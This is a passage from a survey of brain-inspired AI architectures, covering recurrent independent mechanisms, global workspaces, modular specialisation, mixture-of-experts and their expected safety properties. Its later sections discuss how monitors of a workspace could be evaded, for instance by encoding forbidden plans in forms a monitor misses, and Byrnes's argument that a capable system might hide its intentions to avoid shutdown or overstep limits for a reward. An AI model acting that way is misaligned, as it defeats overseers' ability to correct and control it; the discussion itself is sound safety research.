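The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) has the clearest origin in neuroscience, because its designers set out to model the brain. The origin of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is almost as clear. Experiments on mice suggested protecting important connections, although EWC's measure of importance came from Bayesian statistics. EWC is modelled on how the neocortex stabilises its connections and does not draw on the hippocampus.

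*Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (2021) explains that NEC is a version of episodic control, an idea from a 2007 neuroscience paper by Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan. They proposed that when an animal has too little experience to learn a general rule, the hippocampus can guide its behaviour directly by recalling what worked before.

Neuroscience's influence on DQN is less clear. Dharshan Kumaran, a co-author of the DQN paper, told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired parts of the network, and he compared its memory buffer to the hippocampus. DeepMind may well have adopted experience replay because of this parallel with the brain. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already used the method in 1992, three years before the theory appeared, to get more learning out of each experience, without relying on the parallel.

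The DNC's design draws more on the ordinary computer, which also keeps its processor separate from its memory. Its designers pointed out similarities to the hippocampus, such as fast storage after one exposure. Kumaran and colleagues had made the same comparison for its predecessor, the Neural Turing Machine, but noted that others had likened its memory to working memory, the brain's short-term store. Such comparisons are too loose to predict much about how the component will behave, since the same component can be likened to two very different memory systems.

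The sources disagree only about the origin of the transformer's attention mechanism. Rao and colleagues write that the idea of human attention inspired it, whereas Whittington and colleagues say the transformer was developed without the brain in mind. Even if Rao and colleagues are right, human attention differs from hippocampal memory, and the formal links to TEM and Hopfield networks came at least three years after the transformer.

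## Networks that learn their own modules and workspace, 2016 to 2023

The designers of ACT-R, Soar and LIDA decided what each module was for and wrote much of its contents by hand. From about 2016, researchers tried to train modules instead. At first they chose each module's job and training supplied only the contents. In later designs, training determined the jobs too, and the modules learned to communicate through a shared workspace. This removed much of the labour that had limited the older programs, but researchers could no longer know in advance what a given module would do, or whether the modules would divide the work at all.

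### Assigned jobs, learned contents

In 2016 Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which answer questions about pictures. They defined a few types of module, such as one that locates a thing and one that names a property. Given the question "What colour is the cat?", a program that analyses grammar connects a module for finding cats to a module for naming colours. The first marks where the cat is in the picture, and the second uses that area to produce the answer. The question "What colour is the sofa?" uses the same colour module with a different finder. Each module is a small neural network, and all of them learn together from questions and correct answers, without separate training in finding or naming.

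A person can read the chain of modules behind an answer, much as they can read the rules that fired in ACT-R. But the approach works only for tasks that people know how to break into steps, and only when the parser picks the right modules.

In *Amanuensis*, Dean, Chiang and colleagues (2018) sketched a far more ambitious system, an assistant that learns to write software by working alongside an expert programmer. Their document, which accompanied a Stanford University course, matches most components to counterparts in the brain. The component that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex directs attention and fills a global workspace by activating stored knowledge relevant to the current input. A Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), a neural network with a writable memory, connects the assistant to the programmer's code editor.

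The assistant would hold each program in two forms. One is a vector in semantic memory, which neural networks can transform but people cannot read. The other is a structured copy in the DNC, which the assistant can edit and run and the programmer can see on the screen. A separate episodic memory would record each situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation, so that the assistant could reuse a repair that had worked before, such as restoring a missing prefix to a variable's name. The plan combines a workspace with two kinds of memory but does not show that the combination works, and people still designed all the components.

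### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, fixed the number of modules but let the network learn what each one does. They started from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary called the state. In the most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), every part of the state can affect every other part at each step. But many things in the world hardly interact. Two balls in a box, for example, move independently until they collide. To keep k independent processes apart, an ordinary recurrent network would have to learn to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to exactly zero, which is five sixths of them for six processes.

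Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, or RIMs, begin with the state already divided. Each module has its own part of the state and its own weights. At every step, the following happens:

1. Each module computes a query from its state. The network computes a key and a value for each element of the input, and also for a "null" element made of zeros.
2. Each module compares its query with the keys, as in a transformer's attention, and spreads a total weight of 1 over the elements. A module for which the input is irrelevant puts most of its weight on the null element.
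3. The modules with the least weight on the null element win. The designer sets the number of winners in advance.
4. Each winner updates its state using what it read from the input. The losers' states stay exactly as they were.
5. The winners then use attention to read from all the modules, including the losers, and add the result to their own states.

Suppose three modules put weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on the null element, and only two may update. The second and third update because their weights are lowest, and the first keeps its old state. Since the modules are ranked against each other, two would still update if the weights were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, even though the input then matters little to any of them. Training adjusts all the network's parameters to reduce the error on the task, without assigning any module a speciality. The hope is that competition will push the modules towards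 different kinds of input.

In one test, the network received a short string of characters, then a long run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the string. All the networks in the comparison learned the task perfectly in training, when the blanks lasted 50 steps. When the researchers extended the blanks to 200 steps, the RIMs still made no errors, but the error rose to 0.54 for a transformer and 3.56 for the better of two LSTMs (0 is perfect). A different set of modules was active during the blanks, which suggests that the inactive modules could hold the string undisturbed.

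The results on images were less consistent and depended heavily on how many modules the designer chose to have active at each step. The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, reading them pixel by pixel, at 14 × 14 resolution and tested them at 19 × 19. With four of six modules active, the RIMs identified 73% of the digits, compared with 52% for both the larger LSTM and the transformer. With five active, they identified only 43%.

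These are tests of robustness, since the networks faced inputs unlike those in training. In another test, a simulated agent had to fetch an object in a room with unfamiliar distracting objects, and the RIMs did much better than an LSTM, though not perfectly. But in each case the experimenters changed one feature of a task that divides naturally into parts, conditions that should favor such a design. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from competition. When the researchers removed the competition for input on Atari games, performance fell substantially but stayed above the LSTM's.

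### The shared workspace as an algorithm

In the last step of a RIM, each winner reads from every other module separately. Several of the same researchers replaced these pairwise exchanges with a global workspace in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021). The workspace has a small number of slots, each of which holds one vector. Let M be the table of slots, with one slot per row, and R the table of module states, with one module per row. Each round has three steps.

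**Write.** The slots supply the queries, and the modules supply the keys and values:

M ← softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where Q = MW₁, K = RW₂ and V = RW₃

The W matrices hold learned weights, and d is the length of a key. Each row of the softmax shows how one slot is divided among the modules.

**Broadcast.** Every module now reads from the slots. Module k computes a query qₖ from its state hₖ, and each slot j supplies a key cⱼ and a value uⱼ:

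hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼuⱼ, where sₖⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₖ · cⱼ / √d)

**Update.** Each module processes its new state in its own way, and the next round begins.

If three modules match a slot with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so even the weakest writes a little. The researchers also tried a stricter version in which only the k highest-scoring modules may write. With k = 2, the shares become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Another set of learned gates controls how much of the slot's old contents is kept, so the workspace also serves as a memory from one round to the next.

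This differs from Baars's theory in two ways. First, the ordinary softmax gives every module some weight, whereas in the theory the ball in the road displaces thoughts of dinner. Second, the broadcast is selective. All modules can read the same slots, but each reads its own mixture, so two modules may take in quite different information from one broadcast.

When there are many modules, communicating through the workspace takes less computation than pairwise attention. Pairwise attention among n modules requires n² comparisons of a query with a key. With m slots, writing to the workspace takes mn comparisons and reading from it takes another mn. In one experiment, the researchers divided a 64 × 64 pixel image into 256 patches, treated each patch as a module and used eight slots. Pairwise attention would need 256² = 65,536 comparisons per round, while the workspace needs 2 × 8 × 256 = 4,096,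 or one sixteenth as many. Doubling the number of patches would double the number of comparisons for the workspace but quadruple it for pairwise attention. The workspace requires more comparisons than pairwise attention when there are fewer than twice as many modules as slots.

The word "module" applies only loosely to that example. When the researchers added the workspace to a transformer, they counted each position in the input as a specialist. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so these specialists receive different inputs but have the same abilities. The modules in RIMs and related networks have separate weights and can learn different skills.

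### How many slots help

The most informative experiment varied the size of the workspace in a network that had to predict how bouncing balls in a video would move. The baseline was SCOFF, an earlier network whose modules communicate in pairs. The separation score in the table measures how well the network kept different balls in different parts of its state. A score of 1 is perfect, and chance gives about 0.

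| Communication | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (SCOFF) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace, 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace, 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace, 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace, 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace, 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With five slots, the prediction error was less than half the baseline's. With ten, most of that advantage disappeared, which supports the claim that limited capacity is useful in itself and not only as a way to save computation. But two slots were worse than no workspace, so a bottleneck helps only within a certain range, which the designer has to find by trial.

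On a harder task the gain was small. The network had to predict which of 36 squares a target ended up in, from a video in which other objects could cover and carry it. A transformer with the workspace was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary one, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The task was also a poor test of a bottleneck, because the transformer received the video as a sequence of ten items and the workspace had eight slots, so nearly everything could fit.

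The researchers also trained a network with four modules to draw rows of handwritten digits, one pixel at a time, to see how the modules divided the work. When the modules communicated in pairs, the same module was active for every pixel. When they communicated through the workspace, one module handled the middle of the digits, another the gaps between them, and another the areas above and below. People can recognise this division when they see it, but they would be unlikely to think of a module for the gaps beforehand.

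A workspace might also reduce forgetting. On pairs of Atari games learned one after the other, RIMs with a workspace scored a median of 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second than RIMs without one. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to less interference between the games, presumably because the modules divided the knowledge better. The higher scores cannot confirm that explanation or show that modules act on what the workspace broadcasts. Researchers did not test the latter directly until 2026.

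### Translation between trained networks

The networks above learn their modules and workspace together. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) instead proposed connecting networks that already work, such as ones that recognise images, handle language or control a robot arm. Each network represents its inputs as vectors in a latent space, where similar things lie close together. The image network's vector for a tiger has no obvious relation to the language network's vector for the word "tiger", so the two networks cannot exchange information directly. The proposed workspace is another latent space, with learned translations to and from each module.

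The translations could be trained on matched examples, such as pictures with captions, but many pairs of modules have few of these. VanRullen and Kanai therefore borrowed a method from machine translation. If a program translates a French sentence into Japanese and then back into French, the result should match the original. This requirement, called cycle consistency, provides an error to train on even without a reference Japanese translation. The method may work because both languages describe the same world. The words for "cat" and "dog" lie close together and far from the word for "machine" in both, so the two latent spaces have similar shapes that a program can try to align.

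In the proposed design, when a tiger appears, the attention mechanism connects the vision module to the workspace. The workspace immediately translates the image into the format of every other module, producing the word "tiger" and a plan for running away. These translations are available to the other modules, but the system says the word or runs only if the speech or motor module is also connected at that moment. The current task normally determines which modules are connected, through a query that their keys must match, but a very striking input has a "master key" that connects it regardless of the task.

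VanRullen and Kanai predicted that linking the senses in this way would make each module more robust, including against inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive it, but they did not test this. They also left open what should train the attention mechanism and acknowledged that the design might lack self-monitoring, a serious omission for robustness.

### Fewer matched examples

In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) built a version with two modules, one for images and one for text. They took networks trained separately on each kind of data, froze their weights and trained only the connections to the workspace. Let x be the image network's vector for a picture and y the language network's vector for its caption. The encoders eᵥ and eₜ carry images and text into the workspace, and the decoders dᵥ and dₜ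 carry them out. Training rewards four properties, and all except alignment also have a second condition with image and text swapped.

| Property | Condition | Needs matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | dₜ(eᵥ(x)) = y | Yes |
| Alignment | eᵥ(x) = eₜ(y), and different items have different codes | Yes |
| Half cycle | dᵥ(eᵥ(x)) = x | No |
| Full cycle | dᵥ(eₜ(dₜ(eᵥ(x)))) = x | No |

The properties support one another. Suppose a picture of a cat and the word "cat" have the same code in the workspace (alignment), and the text decoder turns the word's code back into "cat" (half cycle). The decoder must then also turn the picture's code into "cat", which is translation. Half cycles can be trained on unmatched pictures and texts, so the network needs fewer matched pairs to learn to translate.

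The system still needs some labelled pictures, because it could pass the full-cycle test perfectly while translating every picture of a cat as "dog" and the word "dog" back into a picture of a cat. Large errors of this kind are less likely because the two latent spaces have similar shapes, but cats and dogs lie close together in both, so the system could still swap them. A few labelled pictures are enough to rule this out.

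Devillers and colleagues found that their system could align and translate between images and text with one-seventh to one-quarter of the matched data that a fully supervised version needed. It performed worse when they removed either the shared workspace or the cycle training. These results are good evidence for learning from few matched examples but little evidence about selection, because the system had only two modules and the researchers let one occupy the workspace at a time, without competition for entry.

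*An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026) adds a selection step to this design. The workspace first trains on random mixtures of its inputs. An attention mechanism later learns to choose among the inputs, so it does not have to learn what to select while the meaning of the codes is still changing. The aim is for the system to rely less on a corrupted input, which is closer to the robustness that VanRullen and Kanai had predicted.

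Other implementations gave the workspace to agents. *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (2024) used it in a simulated factory and in a world of simple shapes. It aimed to have an agent learn a task from one kind of input and perform it from another without retraining, as a robot might need to if its camera failed. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) added a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Its agent first learns a workspace that combines images with lists of physical attributes, then interacts with its environment to learn the world model and how to act.

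Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, trained an agent to move through realistic three-dimensional environments using sight and sound. The workspace architecture performed better and more robustly at smaller working-memory sizes. This fits the idea that selection matters most when storage is limited, but gives less reason to expect an advantage in very large networks.

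### Whether the modules specialise

Most of these experiments measured how well a network performed, which does not show whether its modules divided the work sensibly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* They built tasks from known rules so that they could compare each module's activity with the division of labour it should have learned. In a simplified version, an input might be the numbers 1 and 2 with a label for the rule, and the answer would be 3 if the label means "add" or 2 if it means "multiply". In one family of the actual tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers.

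They gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules. Its answer was

ŷ = Σₘ pₘŷₘ

where ŷₘ is the answer from module m and pₘ is its activation, the share it contributes. They compared four designs:

- a single network without modules;
- a modular network that calculated the activations from the whole input;
- a modular network that calculated them from the rule label alone, so that the numbers could not distract it;
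- an ideal modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The researchers then measured two things that can go wrong. Collapse means that some modules do little or nothing while others handle several rules. Let p(m) be module m's average activation over all the data and R the number of rules. One of their measures looks at the least-used module:

collapse = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

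Poor specialisation means that knowing which rule is in force tells you little about which module is active. One measure of it is

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between modules and rules, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Another measure compares the table of activations with the nearest table in which every rule has a module to itself. In all of them, lower is better. The two formulas give the following results for four equally common rules and four modules.

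| Division of labour | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The second row shows why one measure is not enough. All four modules are active, but none has a distinct function. In the third row, the modules differ, but the third module handles two rules, so someone who saw it active could not tell which rule was in force. Disabling that module would also remove two abilities, while disabling the idle one would remove none.

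Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The ideal network usually performed best and learned fastest, both on familiar data and on data with larger numbers or longer sequences. Its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. With only a few, a single network often did as well or better. The ordinary modular networks generally beat the single network, but often only slightly. They showed both collapse and poor specialisation, which grew worse as the number of rules increased. Making the network choose modules by the rule label helped only a little.

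The modular networks could in principle represent the ideal division, but training did not find it. The formula for ŷ suggests one reason. The correction that module m receives through its answer is multiplied by pₘ, so a module that contributes little early on also learns little. It remains a poor choice, while a module with an early lead keeps improving and takes on more work.

This is strong evidence that building a network out of modules does not by itself make the modules specialize. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, and the results could differ in larger systems. But on real tasks the problem is harder to detect, because nobody has a list of the true rules to compare the modules with. To inspect a system module by module, a designer would first have to establish what each module does.

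Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need further pressure to specialise. In *Building Artificial Neural Circuits for Domain-General Cognition*, Achterberg, Assem and colleagues (2023) suggest a middle course between leaving everything to training and copying the brain's anatomy. They would build in preferences for useful features of the brain's organisation, such as dense connections within a region and fewer between regions, and leave the details to learning. They cite a network that developed several brain-like features when trained with such a preference. This kind of preference encourages separate parts to form but does not determine what each part does.

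### Mixture-of-experts layers

The most widespread modular networks have little to do with the brain. Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which one step of the layer's computation has many alternative versions, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the best few. The output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert that the router did not choose. This has the same form as the modular networks that Mittal and colleagues studied, except that most of the terms vanish. With 64 experts and two active per token, the layer can store 64 experts' worth of knowledge but does only two experts' worth of computation. Designers use these layers mainly for that efficiency.

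Routers can collapse too, and an idle expert wastes memory. Designers often add a load-balancing penalty during training, which encourages the router to use all the experts about equally. The penalty addresses collapse but does not require specialisation, since a router that assigned tokens at random would satisfy it. Such a router would correspond to the second row of the table above. In practice the task creates some pressure for experts to differ, but the differences need not match categories that people would choose, such as grammar, arithmetic or French. Mittal and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the gains of mixture-of-experts systems come from specialisation at all, or from something else, such as being easier to train.

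A token also passes through many such layers, each with its own router and experts, so no single expert handles it all the way through. It is easy to record which experts processed a token, but finding out what those experts do takes further research. Some researchers have since trained language models with experts modelled on particular brain networks, so they can check whether each expert does its intended job.

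## The safety properties expected of brain-like designs, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers began to explain why a brain-like AI system might be safer than a single large network, and in some cases why it might not be. Most of the claimed safety benefits depend on other properties of the design.

| Brain feature | AI counterpart | Expected safety property | What would have to be true |
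|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised regions | Modules with clear interfaces | Assurance: people can check each part separately | Modules interact only through their interfaces, people can read the messages, and combining the modules adds no new behaviour |
| Global workspace | One shared store that every module reads | Assurance: there is one channel to monitor | Everything that matters for safety passes through the store in readable form, and the modules act on it |
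| Built-in expectations about objects and people | Inductive biases, programmed or learned from human behaviour | Robustness and specification: sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations | The system acquires the biases themselves, and they suit a machine |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply basic drives | A fixed reward or cost function | Specification: learning cannot corrupt the goals | Designers can write down the right goals, and the learned parts pursue them |
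| Signals that warn sensory areas of coming movements | A world model that receives a copy of each action | Robustness: fewer hallucinations | The system can test its beliefs by acting, and does so |
| Hippocampus | A store of past episodes that the system can write to | Robustness: answers draw on real events | The system stores the right episodes and retrieves the relevant ones |

### Checking one module at a time

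Mineault and colleagues argue that a cognitive architecture consists of distinct modules with clear interfaces, so people can inspect and verify each module independently. They add that the interfaces are natural places for safety constraints and monitors. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not test it.

A hospital delivery robot might have five modules, for vision, memory, planning, movement and speech. Engineers could show the vision module thousands of pictures of corridors and count how often it misses a person, without starting the motors. If the result was poor, they could retrain that module and test it again. In a single large network, retraining to improve vision might also change how the robot plans or talks.

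To conclude from such tests that the whole robot is safe, the engineers need three more premises:

1. The modules affect one another only through their interfaces.
2. People can read the messages that pass through the interfaces.
3. The combined modules do nothing harmful that tests of the separate modules would miss.

In ACT-R, modules affect one another almost only through the buffers, because the central rules respond only to the buffers' contents. Modules that train together also affect one another through training, because the error from one changes the weights of another. If the vision module reports every distance 10% too short, the planner can learn to add the missing distance. If an engineer later corrected the vision module, the planner would still add that distance, so the robot would overestimate every gap and might start hitting things. Modules can also affect one another through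 the outside world, as when the movement module parks the robot where the camera cannot see the door.

The messages are easy to read in ACT-R, where a buffer might hold "6 follows 5". In the trained workspaces of Goyal and colleagues and of VanRullen and Kanai, the messages are learned vectors. Turning a vector into words takes another trained tool, which somebody also has to check. Some later systems write their plans in English, which helps only if the written plans drive their actions.

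A system built from reliable modules can still be unreliable, even if the interfaces between them are perfect. If each of the robot's five modules is right 99% of the time and the modules fail independently, the chance that all five are right at once is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Independence matters little for a single decision, since the chance is between 95% and 99% however the failures are related, but it matters more over many decisions. If failures are also independent from one decision to the next, the robot has only about a 37% chance of making 20 decisions without any module failing.

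These figures also don't measure harm that occurs when every module works as designed. Suppose the vision module gets a blurred glimpse of a corridor and reports a 70% chance that it is clear. The memory module accurately stores that report. The planner treats agreement between its sources as extra evidence, which is sensible when the sources are independent. But if the planner starts from even odds and counts the same glimpse three times, its confidence rises to 93% and the robot sets off at full speed. Each module would pass its own test. The fault is in the connections, and engineers would find it only by testing the modules together. Inspecting modules separately still helps locate a fault, but it cannot replace tests of the whole system.

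Inspection is harder still when a module is itself a large learned network. Steve Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he gives four reasons not to rely on reading the contents of a brain-like system's world model, its learned picture of how the world works:

- Some knowledge may resist description, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming.
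- There could be millions of entries, each of which takes careful study.
- The system keeps learning, so the analysis goes out of date.
- A company that keeps pausing its system to study it may lose to one that does not.

Byrnes supports such research as one part of a safety plan. He considers it irrelevant whether a brain-like system would be easier to interpret than a language model, because all four problems would remain.

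### One channel to monitor

When every module communicates directly with every other, five modules need 20 one-way links and 20 modules need 380. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) contrasts this with a global workspace, where modules share a single store of limited capacity.

The safety argument relies on both features. If modules exchange information only through the workspace, an inspector needs to watch only that one place, and might be able to keep up if the workspace holds little at a time. For example, the hospital robot's plan to enter an operating theatre would appear in the workspace before the robot moved, and a monitor could block it. Mineault and colleagues claim more generally that modular models let people track how information flows between cognitive processes.

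A monitor that watches the workspace would miss any behaviour that doesn't pass through it. In LIDA, routine behaviour can run without entering the workspace, and much dangerous behaviour may be routine for the system. The workspace's limited capacity also makes inspection harder, since a broadcast such as "enter room 12" may leave out the reasons for entering. In the trained workspace of Goyal and colleagues, each module reads its own mixture of the slots, so different modules can get different messages from the same contents.

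The modules might also ignore the broadcast. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports a trained workspace model that barely uses its broadcast, so monitoring the broadcast would reveal little about that model's behaviour. Training could also stop monitoring from working where it worked before. If designers penalise a system whenever its workspace contains a forbidden plan, they reward it for giving up such plans, but also for representing them in a form the monitor does not recognise.

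### Human-like assumptions

An inductive bias is an assumption a learner brings to new data. A person who sees a child walk behind a parked hospital bed assumes the child still exists and might come out the other side. A robot with the same bias would slow down, even if its training had never included that scene.

Mineault and colleagues expect human-like biases to favour reasonable interpretations of limited data, guide safe exploration and supply defaults when the system is uncertain. They also expect basic social biases to help a system learn appropriate behaviour from a few examples. They argue that people cope fairly safely with unfamiliar situations because of biases like these, so an AI system with such biases would too.

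The main difficulty is getting the biases into the system. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have managed to write them down only in fairly small prototypes. As part of a larger plan to scale up cognitive architectures, they propose to record how people behave in a wide range of tasks and train networks on the records. The networks would absorb the biases without anyone stating them.

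This weakens their argument that a formal description of a system's biases would let researchers predict and prevent unwanted behaviour. A network that has learned its biases from data does not come with such a description, so researchers would still have to extract one.

The network might also copy the behaviour without the bias. Suppose people in the recordings slow down near parked beds, and the beds usually stand in dim corridors. A network could learn to slow down in dim light, match the recordings almost perfectly, and then fail to slow down near beds in a bright ward. Elsewhere in their survey, Mineault and colleagues warn about such shortcuts, noting that a system can imitate people and still fail catastrophically on unfamiliar inputs.

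Existing evidence doesn't show whether training on human data avoids this. Mineault and colleagues cite a project that fine-tuned a language model on data from 160 psychology tasks, and projects of this kind have produced models that predict human behaviour across a broad range of such tasks. But conditions in many psychology tasks stay the same throughout, so the data contain little about how people respond to change. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that change the conditions partway through. Until someone runs these experiments on a large scale, the claim about robustness remains mostly a hypothesis.

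They also suggest looking for biases in tasks where people far outperform AI, and in 2024 they gave ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example. But a system could match people's scores on such puzzles without solving them as people do, so a matching score would be poor evidence that it had acquired human biases.

### Actions, hierarchy and episodes

Rao and colleagues argue that language models need to integrate actions, compositional structure and episodic memory, and they trace several of the models' weaknesses to the lack of these three components, which the brain has. They start from predictive coding, a theory in which the brain, like a language model, learns by predicting its input. Higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas send back the errors. The errors quickly correct the brain's current estimate of the situation and slowly change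 the connections that produced it.

The case for actions begins with an avocado. A language model can write "This avocado is soft", but it has never pressed one and felt it give way. In the proposed design, one network predicts the next state of the world and a separate policy network chooses what to do:

action = π(state)

next state = f(state, action)

Here π is the policy and f is the world model. The policy sends a copy of its action to the world model, which predicts the result. If the system predicts that a ripe avocado will yield when pressed, and the avocado stays firm, the error shows that at least one of the system's beliefs was wrong. Actions can also be internal, such as searching memory, or involve a tool.

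Rao and colleagues expect this grounding to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The argument is strongest for claims about the physical world. A made-up court case is physically possible, so the system would have to look it up, and it would first need some sign that the case might be false.

Separating the policy from the world model also matters for specification. Fine-tuning a language model on human feedback changes the same network that predicts text, and Rao and colleagues object that this makes the model less faithful to its original training data. A separate policy could learn from human feedback without distorting the world model. But it could also learn to produce statements that the world model represents as false, so the separation protects the system's knowledge more than its honesty.

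Compositional structure means building complex things from simpler, reusable parts. A trip to the grocery store divides into leaving the house, driving and finding the avocados, and each of these divides further. In the proposed design, a higher-level state sets up the prediction network for the level below, and a higher-level action sets up a policy for that level. The action "drive to the store" would produce a policy for steering and braking, which runs until the car arrives or something goes wrong, and then control returns to the higher level.

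Such a hierarchy could make the system easier to understand, because an inspector could start with a handful of large steps and look at the details only where needed. But the states and actions at every level are vectors. The labels "drive" and "find the avocados" are only used to explain the design, and a trained system might divide the trip in ways that no person would recognise.

Rao and colleagues propose an episodic memory that the model can write to as well as read. It would keep important episodes, perhaps those with large prediction errors, and replay new combinations of them during an offline "sleep" phase. Existing models can retrieve documents through retrieval-augmented generation, but they often retrieve material that is on topic but misleading, and they still hallucinate. An episodic memory could have the same problems, and it could also contain false or planted memories. Recombined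 episodes describe events that never happened, so the system would need to keep them separate from its records of real ones.

The article by Rao and colleagues is a perspective and does not report tests of the full design. They cite early evidence that language models with added world models reason more coherently about physical situations. One of their earlier models also transferred more easily between tasks because it separated states from actions. They explicitly present the expected gains in energy efficiency and in handling new combinations as hypotheses.

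### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

None of the designs above settles what goals the system should have. Byrnes focuses on this question in a series on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that works on principles similar to the brain's and can do anything human intelligence can. He first published the series in 2022 and revised it in 2026. In *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into parts that learn their contents from scratch and parts that don't.

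More than 90% of the brain by volume belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its learning rules and overall layout are innate, but its outputs are useless early in life and improve only with experience. The rest, the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain. Evolution gave it specific reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold, and the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Human and squirrel brains may have similar learning rules, but a human brain gets a reward for social status and a squirrel brain for burying nuts.

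This division explains why the brain processes sight twice. A mouse needs to run from a dark shape expanding overhead the first time it sees one, since the shape may be a bird. Its genes cannot connect the escape reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns, and which neurons will represent a bird cannot be specified in advance. The steering subsystem therefore has a simple visual processor of its own. For the same reason, it has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity.

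The designers of an AI system would write the reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens, and the system would learn nearly everything else. The designers might reward the wrong thing, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment, or the system might learn motives that differ from the reward function, which is a failure of inner alignment. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes writes that nobody, including him, knows how to solve the problem.

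He expects brain-like AI to be dangerous by default because its designers could make it intelligent without including the drives behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. They would need only a few drives, such as curiosity and perhaps an interest in human speech. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand the world, including other people's ethics, and carry out elaborate plans without caring about ethics themselves. The examples are partly anecdotal, and he grants that these people have some social drives, but even a few clear cases would show that intelligence does not require ordinary human kindness.

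Designers would also be tempted to add drives that serve the designers' own purposes, such as increasing a bank balance. A weak system with this drive might find profitable trades, but a much more capable one might borrow money it could not repay or break into the bank's website. Developers now deal with such behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes argues that this will stop working once a system plans well enough to foresee being switched off, because it could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

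The neuroscientist and engineer Jeff Hawkins holds a similar view of the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion about the danger. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex by itself has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. He argues that a useful agent also needs something to steer it, and that the agent's safety depends on that part.

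His account suggests that brain-like AI could be harder to control than language models. He thinks language models follow instructions sensibly in large part because training on human text teaches them to imitate people. A brain-like agent would learn mainly from rewards and keep learning after its release. Its designers could control its early training, much as parents control a childhood, but not what it encountered in the world after that.

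Byrnes thinks the danger could be avoided. He expects some artificial drives would be good for safety, though nobody has found them. He also points out that people combine goals about the distant future with other kinds of preference, and that societies of such people still developed science and a global economy. But he thinks designers would have to work out how to reproduce this balance before building a powerful system.

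His division of the brain is also controversial. He says researchers who believe in innate mental modules would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. So would Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought with probabilistic programs, the method that Mineault and colleagues want to extend. If those researchers are right, some of the knowledge that keeps people safe may be innate in the cortex, and copying only its learning rules would leave that knowledge out.

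### LeCun's fixed cost module

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presents a design that also has a fixed source of goals. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed six modules, one of which calculates a cost that the whole system is designed to minimize. The table's examples of failure involve a self-driving car.

| Part | Job | Learned or fixed | How it could fail |
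|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the current task | Learned | It prepares perception to look for other cars, and the car overlooks a cyclist |
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Learned | It mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts future states | Learned | It predicts that the tyres will grip on ice |
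| Cost module: intrinsic cost | Scores immediate discomfort, such as damage or breaking a built-in rule | Fixed | It penalises damage to the car but not to a cyclist |
| Cost module: critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Learned | It underestimates a delayed harm |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the cheapest sequence | Search, with a learned shortcut | It finds a plan that looks cheap because of another module's error |
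| Short-term memory | Tracks present and predicted states and their costs | Details left open | It supplies an outdated position for another car |

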